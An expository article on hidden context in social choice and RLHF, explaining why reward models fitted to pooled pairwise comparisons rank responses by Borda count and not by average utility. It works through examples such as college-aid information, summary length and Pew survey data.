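# Hidden context in voters' utilities and what ballots and rankings reveal about welfare

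## Background: votes, utilities and the context they leave out

Hidden context is anything that affects which of two options a person prefers but is missing from the data later used to aggregate or learn preferences. It arises wherever people express themselves by choosing or ranking, including in elections, consumer surveys and the training of AI systems on human judgements. A ballot that ranks a new hospital above a new stadium shows which the voter prefers, but not how much the voter cares about the difference or whether the voter is ill, lives beside the proposed site or plans to move away next year. The voter already knows all this, but its absence matters to anyone who adds up many such ballots hoping to learn which option would leave people better off.

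Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and its work on ballots dates from the 18th century. Machine learning researchers took up the problem much later, when developers began to train language models on large numbers of human choices between pairs of answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) formally defined hidden context and connected the two fields by proving that the usual way of learning from such choices ranks options as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would.

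### Utility, and how much of it a ballot records

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. On an ordinal scale only the order of the numbers matters, while on a cardinal scale the gaps between them also show how strong the preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) discusses this distinction in detail. Suppose a voter ranks Ann above Bob and Bob above Cara. On an ordinal scale, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 300, 2 and 1 or any other numbers in the same order. On a cardinal scale, 300, 2 and 1 describe a voter who badly wants Ann to win and hardly distinguishes between the other two.

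Gaps in utility can be measured in principle. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to do it with lotteries. The voter chooses between Bob for certain and a gamble that elects Ann with probability p and Cara otherwise. The value of p at which the voter is indifferent gives the relative size of the gaps. If the utilities of Ann, Bob and Cara are 3, 2 and 1, that value is one half. If they are 300, 2 and 1, it is about one in 300, since even a slim chance of Ann is worth the risk of Cara. The method yields an interval scale, like Celsius temperature, on which the zero and the unit are arbitrary but it is meaningful to say that one gap is twice another. Utility in this sense represents preference, whereas earlier economists had mostly used the word to mean a quantity of pleasure. Whether the modern kind measures welfare at all is a separate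 and disputed question.

Average utility is the mean of people's utilities for an option, and a utilitarian would choose the option with the highest average. Computing it requires a cardinal scale for each person, and the scales must share a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that adding a different constant to each person's utilities leaves the utilitarian ranking unchanged, because the constants add the same total to every option, but multiplying only one person's utilities by ten can change it. Maximin instead ranks options by how the worst-off person fares under each, and prioritarian rules add up welfare after a transformation that gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. All three standards need numbers that a ranking does not contain.

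Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem founded modern social choice theory, built his framework on preference orderings alone and treated comparisons of preference strength between people as meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that relying on orderings may be reasonable for voting, since organisers often cannot get richer information from voters. It is harder to defend when the purpose is to judge which outcome is better for people.

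The smallest possible ballot is a pairwise comparison, in which a person picks one of two options. A full ranking of k options contains k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of five candidates contains ten. However long the ballot is, each comparison shows only which option the person prefers, not by how much.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose many people compare the same options and an analyst pools the answers, keeping no record of who chose or in what circumstances. What survives for each pair is a win rate, the share of comparisons between the two that the first option won. To turn win rates into scores, analysts most often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score u and sets the probability that a beats b at

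P(a beats b) = exp(βu(a)) / [exp(βu(a)) + exp(βu(b))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(a) − u(b)])).

The second form is the logistic function of the difference in scores. A function that converts a difference in utility into a probability of choice is called a link function. The choice precision, β, determines how sharply choices follow utility. At β = 1, an option that is better by one unit is chosen about 73% of the time, and one that is better by two units about 88% of the time. At β = 5, an option that is better by one unit is chosen more than 99% of the time. Many papers fix β at 1 and account for choice precision in the scale of the scores.

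*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess in 1928, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. One derivation in the paper starts from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's idea that each option has a true strength. Each time a person compares two options, they perceive the strengths with independent random errors and pick whichever looks stronger. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Errors from a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws, give exactly Bradley–Terry, with β higher when the errors are less spread out. The two models usually fit data about equally well.

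On Thurstone's account, a win rate carries cardinal information. An option that wins 88% of comparisons has a larger lead than one that wins 73%, because random error is less likely to overturn a larger lead. But this holds only if people disagree because of error, and the pooled data don't guarantee that. For this reason, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They argue that comparisons encode the probability that one option beats another in a given setting. It is a further assumption that scores generate those probabilities, and real data may violate it.

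The assumption can be tested because it implies that odds multiply. If a beats b at odds of 2 to 1 and b beats c at 2 to 1, then a must beat c at 4 to 1. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two thirds of the voters prefer a to b, and two thirds prefer b to c, but only one third prefer a to c, so the odds are 1 to 2 instead of the required 4 to 1. Each voter is consistent, but no set of scores reproduces their pooled choices, and the best fit gives all three options the same score. Even where the model fits, adding 100 to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero.

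Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this machinery to language models. In the standard sequence described by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a model to imitate good human-written answers. Then annotators, who play the part of voters, compare pairs of the model's outputs. In one example from the survey, two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One names Jacob Zuma, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that office-holders change, and the annotator prefers the second answer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, typically a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. They fit it to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they adjust the original language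 model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The adjusted model is called the policy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When annotators really do disagree, fitting the reward model in effect settles the disagreement for them.

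### A formal model of hidden context

Standard preference learning assumes that utility depends only on the option. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead write utility as u(a, z), where a is the option as recorded in the data and z is the hidden context, which could be a person's identity, a date, an instruction or a passing error of judgement. A probability distribution over z describes how often each context occurs among the people and occasions the data came from. Those people may not be the ones affected by a later decision based on the data.

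Within a single context, choice in this model is sharp. The person picks the option with the higher utility, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. The win rate is the average of these choices over z:

p(a, b) = Pr[u(a, z) > u(b, z)] + ½ Pr[u(a, z) = u(b, z)].

A utilitarian would want the expected utility, ū(a) = E[u(a, z)], which is average utility when z stands for a person. The win rate p(a, b) averages over the same contexts but depends only on the sign of u(a, z) − u(b, z) in each one. A context in which a is slightly better therefore adds as much to p(a, b) as an equally common context in which a is better by a thousand units. The difference in expected utility, ū(a) − ū(b), also takes into account how much better or worse a is in each context.

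The paper distinguishes four situations that fit this template. The first is partial observability, where the person choosing knows something that is missing from the learning system's data. Someone who asks for ideas for a day out may prefer the beach in July and the museum in January. If the data omit the date, the two answers look contradictory.

One dataset can also combine several objectives. In HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, some annotators judged which of two responses was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. Once a developer merges the two parts, the instruction each annotator followed becomes hidden context. Missing context does harm only to the extent that the recorded data fail to reveal it, and here the prompts revealed much of it. Reward models that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on the merged data could largely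 infer from the prompt which standard applied, because most prompts in one part were innocent requests and most in the other were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To isolate the effect of hidden context, the researchers had to relabel half of the data under the opposite instruction, using the language model GPT-3.5 as the annotator.

When the population is diverse, the hidden context z is the identity of the person choosing. One annotator likes brief answers and another likes thorough ones, but a single reward model has to score both kinds for everyone. Elections also have this hidden context, because a secret ballot deliberately conceals the voter's identity, for good reasons unrelated to measuring welfare.

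The remaining case is noisy or irrational choice, as when a tired annotator misjudges an answer. Here z is a set of random errors, one for each option, and u(a, z) = μ(a) + z(a), where μ(a) is the person's underlying utility. With normally distributed errors this is the Thurstone–Mosteller model again, and with Gumbel errors it is Bradley–Terry. So the model that analysts fit to pooled comparisons is a special case of hidden context in which all the context is random error with a particular distribution. If the errors average to zero, the mean of u(a, z) over z is μ(a). Averaging over z in a diverse population is far more contentious, because it trades one person's interests against another's.

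### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a company whose AI assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its users which responses they prefer, and some comparisons concern information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need to know how they could pay for college.

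The paper's example population is 80% high-income, but the paper gives no utilities for it. The utilities below are illustrative, with the response that omits the grant information set to zero for every user.

| Users | Share | Utility of showing the grant information | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | −1 | without the information |
| Low-income | 20% | +10 | with the information |

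The average utility of showing the information is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so a utilitarian would show it. Its win rate is only 20%, because every high-income user votes against it and every low-income user votes for it. The win rate would be the same for any positive gain to low-income users, but average utility is positive only if that gain exceeds 4. With a gain of 2, for example, average utility would be −0.4 and a utilitarian would hide the information.

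The example assumes that users always choose the option with higher utility for them. If they chose with Bradley–Terry noise at β = 1, high-income users would pick the grant information about 27% of the time, because it gives them only one unit less utility, and low-income users would pick it almost always. Its overall win rate would rise to about 42%. With noise, the win rate partly reflects how strongly users prefer an option, though here not enough to change the winner.

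Recording income would help more. The company could then see that low-income users always choose the information and high-income users never do, and show the information only to low-income users. That policy has an average utility of 0.2 × 10 = +2, which is better than showing the information to everyone, and the company can find it without measuring intensity. Measuring intensity is necessary when one decision must cover everyone, as in an election, or when nobody knows which group a user belongs to.

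Without such a record, the 20% does not establish that a minority wants the information. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out which populations are compatible with a given win rate when people must pick one of two options and those with no preference in effect toss a coin. By their result, a 20% win rate fits equally well with the two firm camps of the college example, a population of identical users who each choose the grant information one time in five, and a population in which 60% firmly oppose the information and 40% have no view, so that nobody wants it. It would be sensible to tailor answers to the user in the first case, average out the noise in the second, and ask further questions in the third.

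One can dispute the utilitarian verdict even while accepting the utilities in the table. A rule that counts the intensity of preferences gives great power to whoever feels most strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The college example is persuasive because the students with the intense preference have a serious need, but a small group that wished just as intensely to see others harmed would produce the same numbers.

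A reward model gets only the win rate from the table. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to this one pair with β = 1 gives the response with the grant information a score 1.39 units lower than the response without it, because the natural logarithm of 20/80 is about −1.39. RLHF then trains the assistant toward the response without the grant information, even though the response with it has the higher average utility.

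## What a single score fitted to pooled comparisons measures

With only two options, a Bradley–Terry fit reproduces the win rate exactly, as it did for the Pell Grant response. With three or more, win rates from a mixed population usually break the rule that odds multiply, and then no set of scores matches all of them. The fit still produces scores, and these rank the options by Borda count, whatever mix of people and circumstances produced the comparisons.

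Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this rule for elections in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point from a voter for every rival ranked lower. Each point is a pairwise comparison that the candidate has won, so adding up points amounts to averaging win rates. For n options with pooled win rates p(a, b), the Borda count is

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b),

where the sum includes a's comparison with itself, which counts as a half.

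### Why the fit ranks options by Borda count

Assume that there are unlimited comparisons, that every pair of options comes up equally often, and that each option has its own freely adjustable score s(a). Fix β at 1 and write σ for the logistic function, so that the model's predicted win rate for a over b is σ(s(a) − s(b)). The analyst chooses the scores that minimise the loss

L(s) = −Σ_a Σ_b p(a, b) log σ(s(a) − s(b)),

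which is small when the model gives high probability to the choices people actually made. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to every score is zero. Since p(b, a) = 1 − p(a, b), the derivative with respect to s(a) simplifies to

∂L/∂s(a) = Σ_b [σ(s(a) − s(b)) − p(a, b)].

Setting it to zero means that a's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates. The individual predictions may be wrong as long as the errors cancel. Dividing by n gives

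BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b σ(s(a) − s(b)).

Let f(t) = (1/n) Σ_b σ(t − s(b)). The equation becomes BC(a) = f(s(a)) for every option a. Each term of f rises with t, so f is strictly increasing. One option therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count, which completes the proof.

The argument holds for win rates from any source, as long as the best-fitting scores are finite. An option that wins every comparison would have an infinite score, so analysts add a small penalty on large scores, (λ/2) Σ_a s(a)². This adds λs(a) to the derivative. Because that term also increases with s(a), the ranking is still the Borda ranking.

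Zermelo had already found that actual and predicted average win rates are equal. Bradley and Terry found this again, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. Halpern and colleagues, who trace this history, note that all of these writers assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the win rates. Under that assumption, the option with the greatest true strength also has the highest average win rate. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in close to its present form in 2009. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for comparisons with hidden context, where this link between true strength and average win rate is no longer guaranteed.

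In the college-aid example, the response with the grant information has a Borda count of (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35, and the response without it has 0.65. With two options, ranking by Borda count is the same as majority rule, which is why the fitted score favoured the response without the information. With more options, the two rules can disagree.

### Percentiles in place of utilities

A Borda count is an average over both options and contexts, and the order of averaging makes no difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues average over the options first. Within a single context z, the share of options that a beats is a's percentile among all the options in that context, so

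BC(a) = E[F_z(u(a, z))],

where F_z(x) is the share of options with utility below x in context z, with ties counting half. Expected utility is E[u(a, z)]. The only difference is that F_z converts each utility into a percentile before the averaging starts.

For a low-income student, the grant response beats the other option and ties with itself, so it scores 0.75 whether the student gains ten units from it or a thousandth of a unit. For a high-income student, it scores 0.25. Weighting these scores by each group's share of students gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35, as before.

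Longer lists of options make F_z smoother, but it still cannot exceed 1. Suppose the utilities in some context are roughly normally distributed across the options, so that F_z is S-shaped. An option that improves from average to one standard deviation above average rises from the 50th percentile to the 84th. An option that improves from two standard deviations above average to three gains just as much utility but rises only from about the 98th percentile to just below the 100th. Borda count therefore gives very good and very bad outcomes less weight than expected utility does.

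The conversion also removes differences in scale between people. Someone whose livelihood depends on the answers and someone who is mildly curious have the same range of percentiles. If the utilities of the options were evenly spread over the same range in every context, F_z would be the same straight line and Borda count would rank options as expected utility does. The two rankings diverge to the extent that stakes differ between contexts, or that utilities cluster in part of the range.

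Percentiles carry some information about intensity when a strong preference spans many options. Suppose the college-aid company also tests four responses about private loans. High-income students like them even less than the grant response, while low-income students rank them between the grant response and the response that omits grants. Everyone ranks the grant response above all four loan responses, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.2 + 4)/6, or about 0.78. The response that omits grants has (0.5 + 0.8 + 3.2)/6 = 0.75, because low-income students put it last. The grant response therefore comes first, although 80% of users prefer the one that omits grants. This result agrees with average utility here, but it depends on how many loan responses the company chose to test. With three, the two leading responses would tie, and with two, the grant response would lose.

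Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem by training a model on simulated choices between numbers from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 was always worth a. From 0.8 upward, a hidden coin toss made all options worth either 2a or nothing, so expected utility was still a and was highest at 1. According to the identity, Borda count should instead fall from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, because a bad toss sends an option to the bottom of the list, while a good toss can barely raise an option that is already near the top. The learned scores closely followed Borda count and departed from expected utility.

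### When the ranking matches expected utility, and when it does not

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which hidden context does not change the ranking. An option's residual, u(a, z) − ū(a), is the difference between its utility in a given context and its expected utility. If the residuals are independent across options and all have the same distribution, the fitted scores rank the options by expected utility. The difference between two residuals must also be as likely to be positive as negative and sometimes be close to zero, which is true for normal and uniform distributions.

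Under this condition, an option with higher expected utility has the same distribution of utilities as one with lower expected utility, but shifted upward. It therefore does at least as well against any third option and wins more than half of its direct comparisons with the lower-utility option, so its Borda count must be higher.

The condition reasonably describes tired or careless annotators whose errors are equally large for every answer, but differences in what people want seldom satisfy it. In the college-aid example, the utility of the response that omits the grant information is set to zero for everyone, so its residual is always zero. The residual of the grant response is −2.2 for high-income students and +8.8 for low-income students, so the two responses have very different residual distributions. Independence also tends to fail, since a student who values one response about grants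 will probably value another. The ranking may still be right when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case where such errors occur even though the majority in every pair prefers the option with higher expected utility. The errors in this case therefore don't come from majorities outvoting people with more at stake.

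| Share of contexts | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Expected utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Option a beats each of the others 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. Majority voting would rank them a, b, c, the same order as expected utility. The Bradley–Terry fit puts b first because b's frequent wins over c raise its average win rate by more than its losses to a lower it. In 60% of contexts a is far better than both b and c, but Borda count counts this as only two wins, and it also counts b's one-unit advantage over c as a full win.

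With c's score set to zero, the fitted scores in this example are about 1.03 for a and 1.17 for b. These scores imply that a beats b 46% of the time, but a actually wins 60% of the time. A developer who looked only at the scores, without comparing predicted and actual win rates, would have no reason to suspect the discrepancy.

### Which options are compared

If some options appear in the data more often than others, the theorem still holds, but BC(a) becomes an average of a's win rates against each opponent, weighted by how often that opponent appears. Whoever assembles the comparisons sets these weights. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on them. The paper deals with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model, but the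 Borda result applies with or without that step.

In one example, users belong to two equally common types and choose among three responses with Bradley–Terry noise at β = 1.

| Response | Utility for type A | Utility for type B | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the first two responses appear equally often and the third has a share of 0.02. The second response then has the highest score, and it also has the highest average utility. Raising the third response's share to 0.04 gives the first response the highest score, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons.

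The order of the first two responses reverses easily in this example because they almost tie in direct comparison, at 49.8% to 50.2%. Their order therefore depends on how they do against the third, which the first beats 57% of the time and the second 52%. The reversal comes at a share of about 0.037. If one option had a clear lead over the other, reversing their order would take a much larger change in the mix.

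The amount of noise matters too. With all three responses equally common, the fit gives the highest score to the first response at β = 1 and to the second at β = ½. The noisier choices lead to the better answer here because type B's strong preference for the second response then produces win rates further below their ceiling. Adding an option can also change the ranking. If the third response had a utility of 2 for everyone, it would be nobody's favourite, but including it would move the first response ahead of the second, with Borda counts of 0.62 and 0.55. This violates what social choice theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on what people think of a third.

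Shirali and colleagues use the length of summaries to show how a compromise can win. One third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. A long summary has utility 4 for the first group and 0 for the other two, a short one has utility 4 for the second group and 0 for the other two, and a medium one has utility 1 for all three. The medium summary has the highest Borda count, even though its average utility is 1 and the average for both the short and long summaries is 4/3.

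With the noise that the paper assumes, the medium summary leads by only 0.502 to 0.499. If people always chose the summary they preferred, it would lead by 0.61 to 0.44. The size of the gap matters once a developer trains a language model on the scores. Idealised RLHF multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(k × score) and then rescales, where k is larger when the penalty for departing from the original model is weaker. At k = 10, the odds of a medium summary over a short one rise by about 14% in the noisy case and about a thousandfold in the noiseless one.

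It's also debatable whether the medium summary is the wrong answer. A short summary is worth nothing to two thirds of the users, while a medium one is worth something to everybody. Maximin would also select the medium summary. The example shows only that the fit does not maximise average utility.

To see whether such reversals occur with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In one question, Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with neither leaning (7%). They inferred each group's utilities by assuming that the share of the group picking an answer is proportional to the exponential of that answer's utility. When all answers were equally common in the comparisons, "not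 too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans and the second of the unaligned group, had the highest average utility. Shifting a fifth of the weight in the comparisons from some answers to others changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

The researchers repeated the exercise on 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. Some reweighting of the answers would change the Borda ranking in 306 of them (20%) and the top answer in 136. In half of the 306, shifting 23% of the weight was enough to change the ranking. Because the researchers searched for the most effective reweighting, these figures indicate how fragile the rankings are, not how often an ordinary dataset would change them. According to the paper's appendix, Borda count and average utility agreed on most questions, possibly because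 the political groups often answered alike.

A more basic limitation of the survey evidence is that a respondent who says "not at all likely" is predicting their own behaviour, so it's hard to say what it would mean to choose that answer for everyone. The utilities are also calculated from the share of respondents who gave each answer, with no separate measure of how much anyone cared. The exercise shows that realistic patterns of disagreement can produce the reversals found in constructed examples, but it does not show that anyone would be worse off.

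Shirali and colleagues also measured the effect on a trained reward model, using prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. They replaced the human choices with those of three simulated types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length texts. A standard reward model fitted to the anonymous choices agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, while a method that used labels from all three types reached 93.9%. Pooling anonymous choices therefore seems to explain less than half of the standard model's errors in this experiment.

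### Near-duplicate options

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, which differ in wording or in the order of their points. Each version counts as a separate opponent in the Borda average. In the example with options a, b and c, suppose the dataset gains two paraphrases of b, which tie with b and with each other and do as well as b against a and c. Option a beats all three versions of b 60% of the time, so its Borda count is now (0.5 + 3 × 0.6 + 0.6)/5 = 0.58. Each version of b has (0.5 + 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.9)/5 = 0.56, so the two paraphrases move a into first place. Paraphrases of c would instead have increased b's lead, because b beats c 90% of the time and a beats c only 60% of the time.

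Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that Bradley–Terry fitting is vulnerable to near-duplicates in general. It fails a standard that Halpern and colleagues describe, under which a near-copy of an existing response should get almost the same score as the original and hardly change the scores of the others. Procaccia and coauthors restore this property by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies then split the weight that one of them would have had alone. The method requires a measure of distance between responses, so someone still has to decide when two responses are similar enough to count as one.

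Correcting for duplicates does not bring the ranking closer to average utility. In the example above, the unweighted fit with the paraphrases happened to put the option with the highest expected utility first. Weights that cancelled out the paraphrases would put b back on top instead.

### Reward models of restricted form

When every option has its own adjustable score, the fit always respects a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to some third option also prefers a to that option, so a has the higher Borda count. But a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes scores from features of the text, and changing one response's score changes the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

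Their theorem covers reward models in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as when a developer trains only the final layer of a language model. The proof uses six responses with two features each: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and a near-copy of each. The copy of c is c′ = (−ε, ε/2), where ε is very small and the ½ is one of the values the proof allows.

These illustrative preferences give the same rankings as the proof. Three quarters of annotators attach a weight of 1 to the first feature and 4 to the second, so they rank a above b and b above c. The remaining quarter attach weights of −1 and 0, so they rank the three in reverse order. Everyone prefers c′ to c, the majority because its second feature is slightly higher and the minority because its first feature is slightly lower.

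In the pooled data, the win rate is 75% for a over b, for b over c and for a over c. The best fit to these win rates puts b's score halfway between those of c and a. Going from c to b adds one unit of both features, while going from b to a adds one unit of the first feature only. These two steps are worth the same only if the second feature is worth nothing. The fitted weights are about 0.76 and 0, which put c′ below c. The comparisons between c′ and c cannot correct this order, because their features are so similar that any reasonable weights give them almost the same score, and their order hardly affects the loss.

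A weighted sum of features can rank c′ above c, and a model with the average of the annotators' own weights, 0.5 and 3, does so. The error comes from fitting the weights to pooled comparisons. Ge and colleagues prove the result for a broad class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss, and Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended it to more flexible reward models. The result remains an existence proof, with no estimate of how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference. The theorem also does not cover training the features along with the final layer, which developers commonly do.

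*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first arises when the features fail to distinguish responses that people do distinguish, and the second when the pooled preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second by separating responses that the model had treated as the same. In experiments on two datasets of human preferences (about jokes and sushi) and one of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of feature dimensions.

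### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Everything so far assumes the fit uses actual win rates. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent projects instead collect several judgements on each pair, keep the majority's choice as the label and discard the split as noise. A 51 to 49 split then looks the same in the training data as a 99 to 1 split.

This changes the voting rule from Borda count to the Copeland rule. Every win rate becomes 1, 0 or, for an exact tie, ½, so an option's average win rate is now the share of other options it beats by majority vote, with a tie counting as half. If one option beats every other by majority, the Copeland rule always ranks it first, but Borda count may not. In the example with a, b and c, majority labels, which discard the margins, would put a first, and a has the highest expected utility.

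That is more luck than a reason to prefer majority labels. Both rules give the same result in the college-aid example. They also agree in the summaries example when people choose without noise, because the medium length beats each of the others by two to one. Majority labels also remove what little the margins reveal about intensity. In the version of the college-aid example with four loan responses, the response without the grant information beats every other response by majority, so the Copeland rule ranks it first again. With Bradley–Terry noise, the margins reveal more about intensity, so majority labels lose more information.

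### What can be said for Borda count

Borda count suits the data developers have, which is pooled comparisons. Many other voting rules also award points by rank, including plurality, which gives one point for first place and none for any other. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and its rescaled versions are the only such rules that an analyst can apply to pooled comparisons. Suppose one voter ranks three options b-a-c and another ranks them c-a-b. Every pair is tied, as it would be if the rankings were a-b-c and c-b-a. The pooled comparisons are identical in the two cases, but plurality gives b one point in the first and none in the second. Borda count gives all three options the same score in both.

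It also tends to select options that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe its typical winner as a compromise that does well against many alternatives, even if another option has more enthusiastic supporters. Polarising options do worse because the people who dislike them rank them near the bottom. When a chatbot must give everyone the same answer on a contested subject, a broadly acceptable answer may be a better aim than the one with the highest average utility, which a small group with very intense preferences can determine. The long-standing objection is that such a rule favours bland options over distinctive ones, which may poorly serve someone who wants a poem or a frank opinion.

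These arguments are strongest when the list of options is sensible and people rank honestly, though Borda count gives voters a well-known incentive to misreport their preferences. A town choosing among five proposals for a building site can publish the list and debate it before the vote. In RLHF, the list is usually whatever a language model generated, and the annotators who compare the responses have no control over which ones appear or how often.

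## Why comparisons alone cannot identify average utility

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Pooled comparisons do not identify average utility, or even which of two options has more of it, because two populations with different average utilities can produce identical win rates. Any rule that uses only win rates then gives both populations the same ranking, which may be right for one and wrong for the other. Replacing Borda count with another of these rules, such as majority voting, does not solve this problem.

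### The impossibility theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner, meaning any procedure that always returns the same scores for the same data, there is some population for which its scores fail to rank the options by expected utility. In their setting, the learner receives unlimited pooled comparisons of every pair of options, and in each context people choose whichever option has the higher utility.

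Two options and two equally common contexts are enough for the proof. Option a has utility 0 in both contexts. In the first population, option b has utility 3 in one context and −1 in the other, so its expected utility is 1. In the second population, b has utilities 1 and −3, so its expected utility is −1. Option b wins half of its comparisons with a in both populations, so the learner returns the same scores for both. Those scores are wrong for the second population if they place b above a, and wrong for the first if they place b level with a or below it.

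The same thing happens when the split is uneven. Here is the college-aid example again, next to a population in which low-income students gain much less from the grant information.

| | Share | Utility if the need is great | Utility if the need is slight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income users | 80% | −1 | −1 |
| Low-income users | 20% | +10 | +1 |
| **Average utility** | | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| **Win rate** | | 20% | 20% |

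A utilitarian would show the information to the first population, where the need is great, and withhold it from the second, where the need is slight. The Bradley–Terry fit gives showing the information the same score, −1.39, in both populations, and so ranks it below withholding in both. This ranking is wrong for the first population, and reversing it would make it wrong for the second.

If people choose without error, their choices determine which of two options has the higher average utility only when everyone prefers the same one. Any other win rate is compatible with either order, because multiplying the utilities of everyone who prefers the option with the lower average by a large enough number reverses the order without changing anyone's choice. Limits on how much anyone can gain or lose narrow the possibilities, but often not enough. If nobody's utility can change by more than one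 unit, a win rate of 20% is compatible with an average change anywhere between −0.8, where opponents lose a full unit and supporters gain almost nothing, and +0.2, where supporters gain a full unit and opponents lose almost nothing.

Multiplying a person's utilities by a positive number also preserves that person's complete ranking. So a company that recorded every user's name, income and error-free ranking of a hundred responses still could not calculate average utility.

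### Why random choice does not remove the problem

The theorem assumes that people choose without error. Real choices are noisier, and in the Bradley–Terry model win rates then depend on the strength of preferences, but they still do not directly give the average utility gap that a utilitarian wants. Let d be a person's gap in utility between two options and F the link function that turns the gap into a probability of choice. The pooled win rate is the average of F(d) over people, not the average of d.

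If F were linear, say F(d) = ½ + 0.1d, the win rate would be ½ plus a tenth of the average gap, so an analyst could calculate the average gap from the data. Halpern and colleagues explain that with any nonlinear link function, populations with different average utilities can produce identical win rates, even when there are only two responses. A linear link cannot hold for gaps of every size, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. In this example, it would fail for gaps of more than five units.

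The logistic link of the Bradley–Terry model is close to linear for small gaps and nearly flat for large ones. In the college-aid example with β = 1, if low-income students gain 3 units from the grant response, it wins 40.6% of comparisons and average utility is −0.2. If they gain 10 units, the win rate is 41.5% and average utility is +1.2. If they gain 100, average utility rises to +19.2, but the win rate increases by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. Even with perfectly precise win rates, an analyst could not infer average utility without knowing the make-up of the population. Identical users who each prefer the other response by 0.34 units would also produce a win rate of 41.5%.

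The two averages can have opposite signs under any nonlinear link that treats the options symmetrically, because the choice probability's distance from 50% is then not proportional to the utility gap. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a gap of 1 moves the probability 23 percentage points from 50%, and a gap of 4 moves it 48 points, only about twice as far. Suppose 67.6% of people gain 1 unit of utility from an option and 32.4% lose 4. The two groups' effects on the win rate cancel, so it is 50%, but the average change in utility is −0.62. If the first group instead loses 1 unit and the second gains 4, the win rate is still 50% but the average is +0.62.

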